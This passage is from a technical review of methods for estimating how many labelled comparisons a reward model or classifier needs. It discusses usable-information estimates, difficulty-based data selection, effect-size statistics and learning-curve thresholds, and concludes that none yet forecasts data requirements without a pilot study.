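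A reward model can also need far more data from one dataset than from another with the same usable information. Suppose that in one dataset annotators choose the longer response 80% of the time, and nothing else affects their choices. In another, they choose the better response 80% of the time, and quality depends equally on 4,096 features. With enough data, a linear reward model can extract 0.28 bits per comparison from either. By the large-sample formula, estimating the margins with a typical error of half their size takes about a dozen comparisons for the first dataset and 53,000 for the second.

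The estimate also depends on the amount of training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked this on one of the inference datasets and found that 80% of the training set gave the same estimate as all of it, which suggests that the dataset was large enough. This check is a learning curve, so a planner who can run it has already collected the data whose amount they wanted to forecast.

Measures of difficulty for single comparisons have the same limitation. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the margin implied by a language model's own probabilities. The ranking determines which pairs to train on, but the researchers set the number at 10% of every dataset. The method therefore keeps about 8,000 of 80,000 Skywork pairs and 38,500 of 385,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences.

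Hatamian, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Statistical Effect Size on Model Performance*, tested whether a simple statistic can predict how much data a model needs. They took subsets of 500 rows from a census dataset and a bank marketing dataset. For each subset, they measured how far apart the two classes were, using both the average difference over single features and the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between features. They then trained four kinds of model on each subset and recorded the slope of the learning curve.

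The feature-by-feature average explained only 1.3% of the variation in slope, and the Mahalanobis distance had no detectable relationship with slope in either dataset. The distance predicted final performance better, explaining about 10% of the variation in accuracy on the bank data. It therefore seems more useful for ranking data by difficulty than for forecasting learning curves. But the test was hard to pass, because random subsets of one dataset are all about equally difficult, which left little variation to explain, and combining four kinds of model in one correlation added noise. Separation between classes might still predict the differences between datasets. Both measures require labels, so a pilot would still be needed even if they could replace its learning curve.

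*A Statistical Approach to Estimating Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* (2026) does produce a sample size. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is linear within each of many small regions of its input space. The method calculates the sample size needed to detect an effect of a chosen strength in each region, then combines the results according to the regions' volumes. It needs a trained network, so a planner would again have to start with a pilot. The result is also a sample size for detecting an effect, as in a choice experiment, which doesn't translate directly into pairwise accuracy.

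Any forecast of how much data is needed also depends on what counts as enough. Chang and colleagues forecast the point at which a text classifier's learning curve becomes nearly flat. When they relaxed the threshold for "nearly flat" from 0.1 to 0.3, the forecast fell from 16,800 examples to 3,325 for film reviews and from 82,320 to 23,521 for news articles. Ranking datasets by difficulty doesn't require a threshold, which is one reason a ranking is easier to get right.

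For reward models, nobody appears to have computed a statistic on many unlabelled datasets and checked it against the number of comparisons each one later needed. Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity table covers only four datasets. An 80% chance of detecting even a true correlation of 0.5 would require about 30, each with its own learning curve.
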